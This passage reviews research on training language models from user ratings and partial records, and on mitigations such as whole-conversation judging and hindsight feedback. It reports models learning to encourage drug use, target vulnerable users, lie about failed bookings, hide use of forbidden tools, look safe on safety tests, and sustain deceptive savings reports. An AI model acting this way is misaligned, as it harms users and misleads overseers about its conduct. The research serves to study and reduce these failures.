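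Lang and colleagues call the remaining uncertainty "ambiguity". One of the three successes also had ambiguity, and they attribute that success to luck. In the other two, which involved installing a different program, the choices fully determined the returns. When choices do so, small mistakes about the judge's beliefs cause only small errors in the learned returns.

Beliefs differ between judges, though, and nobody has a belief about every detail of a computer's state. Lang and colleagues suggest modelling only what judges believe about the features they care about. Another option is to combine many judgements of partial records with a few judgements of complete ones, which take more effort. The judge could also question the agent about what happened, but this requires finding out what the agent actually believes.

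### Training on users' reactions

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when a language model trains on ratings from the people it talks to. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, and used other language models to simulate the users. In each round, a program added up the user's ratings for each conversation and selected the conversations with the highest and lowest totals. Training then made every reply in the highest-rated conversations more likely and every reply in the lowest-rated ones less likely.

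| Task | Steps per conversation | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | 1 | Encourage harmful habits, such as drug use |
| Help with bookings | 2 | Claim that failed bookings had succeeded, or steer users away from booking |
| Advice on a risky action | 2 | Leave out the dangers, so that more users went ahead |
| Political questions | 1 | Agree strongly with users, however extreme their views |

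In the booking task, as with the hidden CUDA error, the user can't see that something has failed, in this case the booking tool. A model that admits the failure tends to get a bad rating.

In the main tests, all users gave feedback that a model could exploit. For the therapy task, Williams and colleagues also tried a mixed population, in which only some users rewarded the model for encouraging a harmful habit. Even when these were 2% of users, the model learned to encourage the habit in them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It could tell users apart by background notes on their history and character, and it still targeted the vulnerable users when the notes didn't describe them as gullible.

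Mixing ordinary safety data into the training did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when safety data made up 75% of the total. But it improved the model's scores on safety tests, which could make a harmful model look safe. Tests for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and toxicity often showed no change after training on user feedback.

Williams and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training. This often reduced the harm, but no version of the filter worked in every task. In the therapy and political tasks, the filter removed most of the harmful conversations, but the model could still learn harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained. In the booking task, the model stopped lying about bookings and instead talked users out of making them, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in this weather.

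Simulated users may be easier to exploit than real ones. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) has since tested a milder version on real users, using a chatbot trained partly to attract "love" reactions. Each version of the chatbot was tested on at least a million prompts. A moderate weight on these reactions raised their rate by 9.7%, and a heavy weight raised it by 28%. The gains were largest in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The heavily weighted version also began to end conversations unnecessarily. This is reward hacking, but it isn't evidence of deception.

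The evidence on deception is stronger for agents that use tools. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) trained agents for task success, with raters who saw only part of each agent's history. Deception rose to nearly 100% in all three tasks, which were role-playing, online shopping and answering questions by search. In the search task, some agents used forbidden tools without disclosing it. The paper's own training method brought deception close to zero. In the search and shopping tasks, it also produced more successes without forbidden tools than any of the alternatives.

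### Rating replies or whole conversations

Models may flatter users because training rewards each reply separately. *Position* (2026) argues that ratings of single replies favour agreement and validation, even when doubt or disagreement would serve the user better. Trained judges can have a similar bias. Sharma and colleagues found that a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies sometimes preferred the reply with more potential to distort a user's beliefs, values or actions.

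Rewarding a model for the whole conversation doesn't by itself stop it from exploiting the reward model. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) compared training on single replies with training on whole conversations, where the reward was the average score of all the replies. In both cases, the model learned some of the same exploits, such as asking several questions at once or offering users a list of options. But the reward model still scored one reply at a time, with the conversation so far as context. The comparison therefore shows the effect of crediting replies with later scores, not the effect of having a judge assess the finished conversation.

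In *Stabilizing Long-term Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning with Gated Rewards* (2025), the total reward kept rising while the outcome reward fell, as with the summed step scores for maths problems.

*Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) based the reward on the finished conversation. A model played a seller trying to get a buyer to view a house. Another model estimated the buyer's beliefs about the house before and after the conversation. The deception score, called belief misalignment, measures how much further from the truth those beliefs moved. When 20 people rated 60 dialogues for deceptiveness, this score had a correlation of 0.79 with their ratings, compared with 0.58 to 0.67 for three measures that judged the seller's statements one by one.

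The table shows some of the training results. KTO and PPO are two training algorithms.

| Training | Task reward | Belief misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Task reward only (KTO) | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Less deception (KTO) | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| Task reward and less deception (KTO) | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| Less deception (PPO) | 0.40 | 0.11 |

Judging the whole conversation can clearly reduce deception when the judge knows the truth. The paper's headline figure, a 77.6% reduction, compares the last row with a different model, the instruction-tuned version of Llama, which scored 0.49. Training on task reward alone didn't increase deception much, but it didn't increase the task reward either, so it is weak evidence of how a seller that had learned to succeed would behave.

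The penalty worked because the judge had the true facts about the house. A judge who had to rely on the seller's description could be deceived just as the buyer could. The formula divides the change in beliefs by the number of replies, so unless later rescaling corrects for this, a seller could halve its penalty by spreading the same deception over twice as many replies.

### Feedback after the consequences are known

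A judge who doesn't know the facts at the time may learn them later. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared feedback given at the end of a conversation with feedback given after its consequences. In their main setting, a chatbot advises a customer who needs a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot can see which products have the feature, but the customer can't.

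A customer who rates the chatbot at the end of the conversation has to predict how her purchase will turn out, so the chatbot can earn a high rating by making her too optimistic. In the hindsight version, a language model first simulates what she buys and whether it meets her needs, then rates the chatbot on her behalf. The chatbot's claims about the product affect the simulated outcome only through her decision to buy it. Even if the simulation makes mistakes, the chatbot can't exploit them by making its claims more misleading.

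After training on immediate feedback, one chatbot falsely told a customer that two televisions had 8K resolution, but after training with hindsight it correctly said that none did. Liang and colleagues then tested both kinds of chatbot on 200 people. "True utility" is −1 for buying an unsuitable product, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for buying a suitable product, depending on its price.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
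|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The chatbots received almost the same immediate ratings, although one gave much worse advice. Hindsight feedback also helped on other tests. An average score for avoiding false statements was 0.44 before training, 0.43 after training with immediate feedback and 0.50 after training with hindsight feedback. Sycophancy changed less, rising from 68.5% to 70.0% with immediate feedback and falling to 66.7% with hindsight feedback.

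This is good evidence that hindsight discourages lies that a purchase soon exposes. But in the study with people, customers who didn't buy anything learned no more about the products. If a chatbot wrongly told a customer that no television met her needs, her later rating would not reflect the mistake. Liang and colleagues also tried giving the simulated customer complete information about the outcome, which could expose such mistakes, but real customers seldom have that information.

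### What a longer record can reward

The booking task shows how hindsight could replace one deception with another. Suppose a booking has failed and the user gives these ratings out of 10:

| What the model does | Rating at once | Rating after the travel date |
|---|---|---|
| Admits the failure | 3 | 6 |
| Claims the booking succeeded | 9 | 1 |
| Talks the user out of the trip | 6 | 7 |

The lie gets the highest rating when feedback is immediate. When feedback comes later, the lie gets a very low rating, and talking the user out of the trip gets the highest, because she never finds out that the booking failed. These ratings are invented, but the model in the booking experiment also switched from open lies to talking users out of trips when the filter removed the lies.

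Feedback given in hindsight can also come too early to reflect the harm. In Williams and colleagues' advice task, simulated users who took the risky action had a good experience and gave higher ratings afterwards, so the model learned to encourage them. Williams and colleagues call this setup unrealistic, but some harmful choices do feel good at first. A new smoker might enjoy the first month and fall ill decades later, when it is too late for training to use their feedback.

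Waiting longer to judge doesn't help if the measure is wrong. *Position* describes a user whose late-night chat with an assistant turned into days of continuous engagement, while his sleep and eating deteriorated. A reward for keeping users engaged over many days would have counted this as a success.

Longer records also take longer to check. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* attributes the deception it found to raters who rarely inspect an agent's whole history. If a judge has time to read 50 steps, she can check all of a 50-step episode but only a tenth of a 500-step one.

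A judgement of the whole trajectory can also reward the agent for keeping up a deception. Lang and colleagues imagine an AI system that manages someone's savings and falsely reports that they are growing. Suppose the owner rates the system once a year, and training credits all twelve monthly reports with her rating. The system gets a reward of 6 for an honest year, 10 for a year of false reports that she never notices, and 0 if she discovers the deception. If she has a 5% chance of noticing each month, lying all year earns 5.4 on average, which is less than honesty earns. If the system learns to keep its reports consistent and the chance falls to 2%, the average rises to 7.8 and lying earns more than honesty.

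A longer record gives the owner more chances to notice deception, but rewarding the whole trajectory also reinforces early reports that make later lies easier to believe. MONA removes this multi-step incentive by not crediting a step with later results. If all the owner's information comes from the system, even ten years of reports may not expose a lie that one bank statement could.

Williams and colleagues trained models on conversations of up to ten steps to test whether longer horizons make manipulation worse. Harmful behaviour didn't increase noticeably compared with one or two steps, but training was unstable, and they concluded that their method wasn't good enough at optimising over that many steps. They expect manipulation to become more effective as such methods improve.
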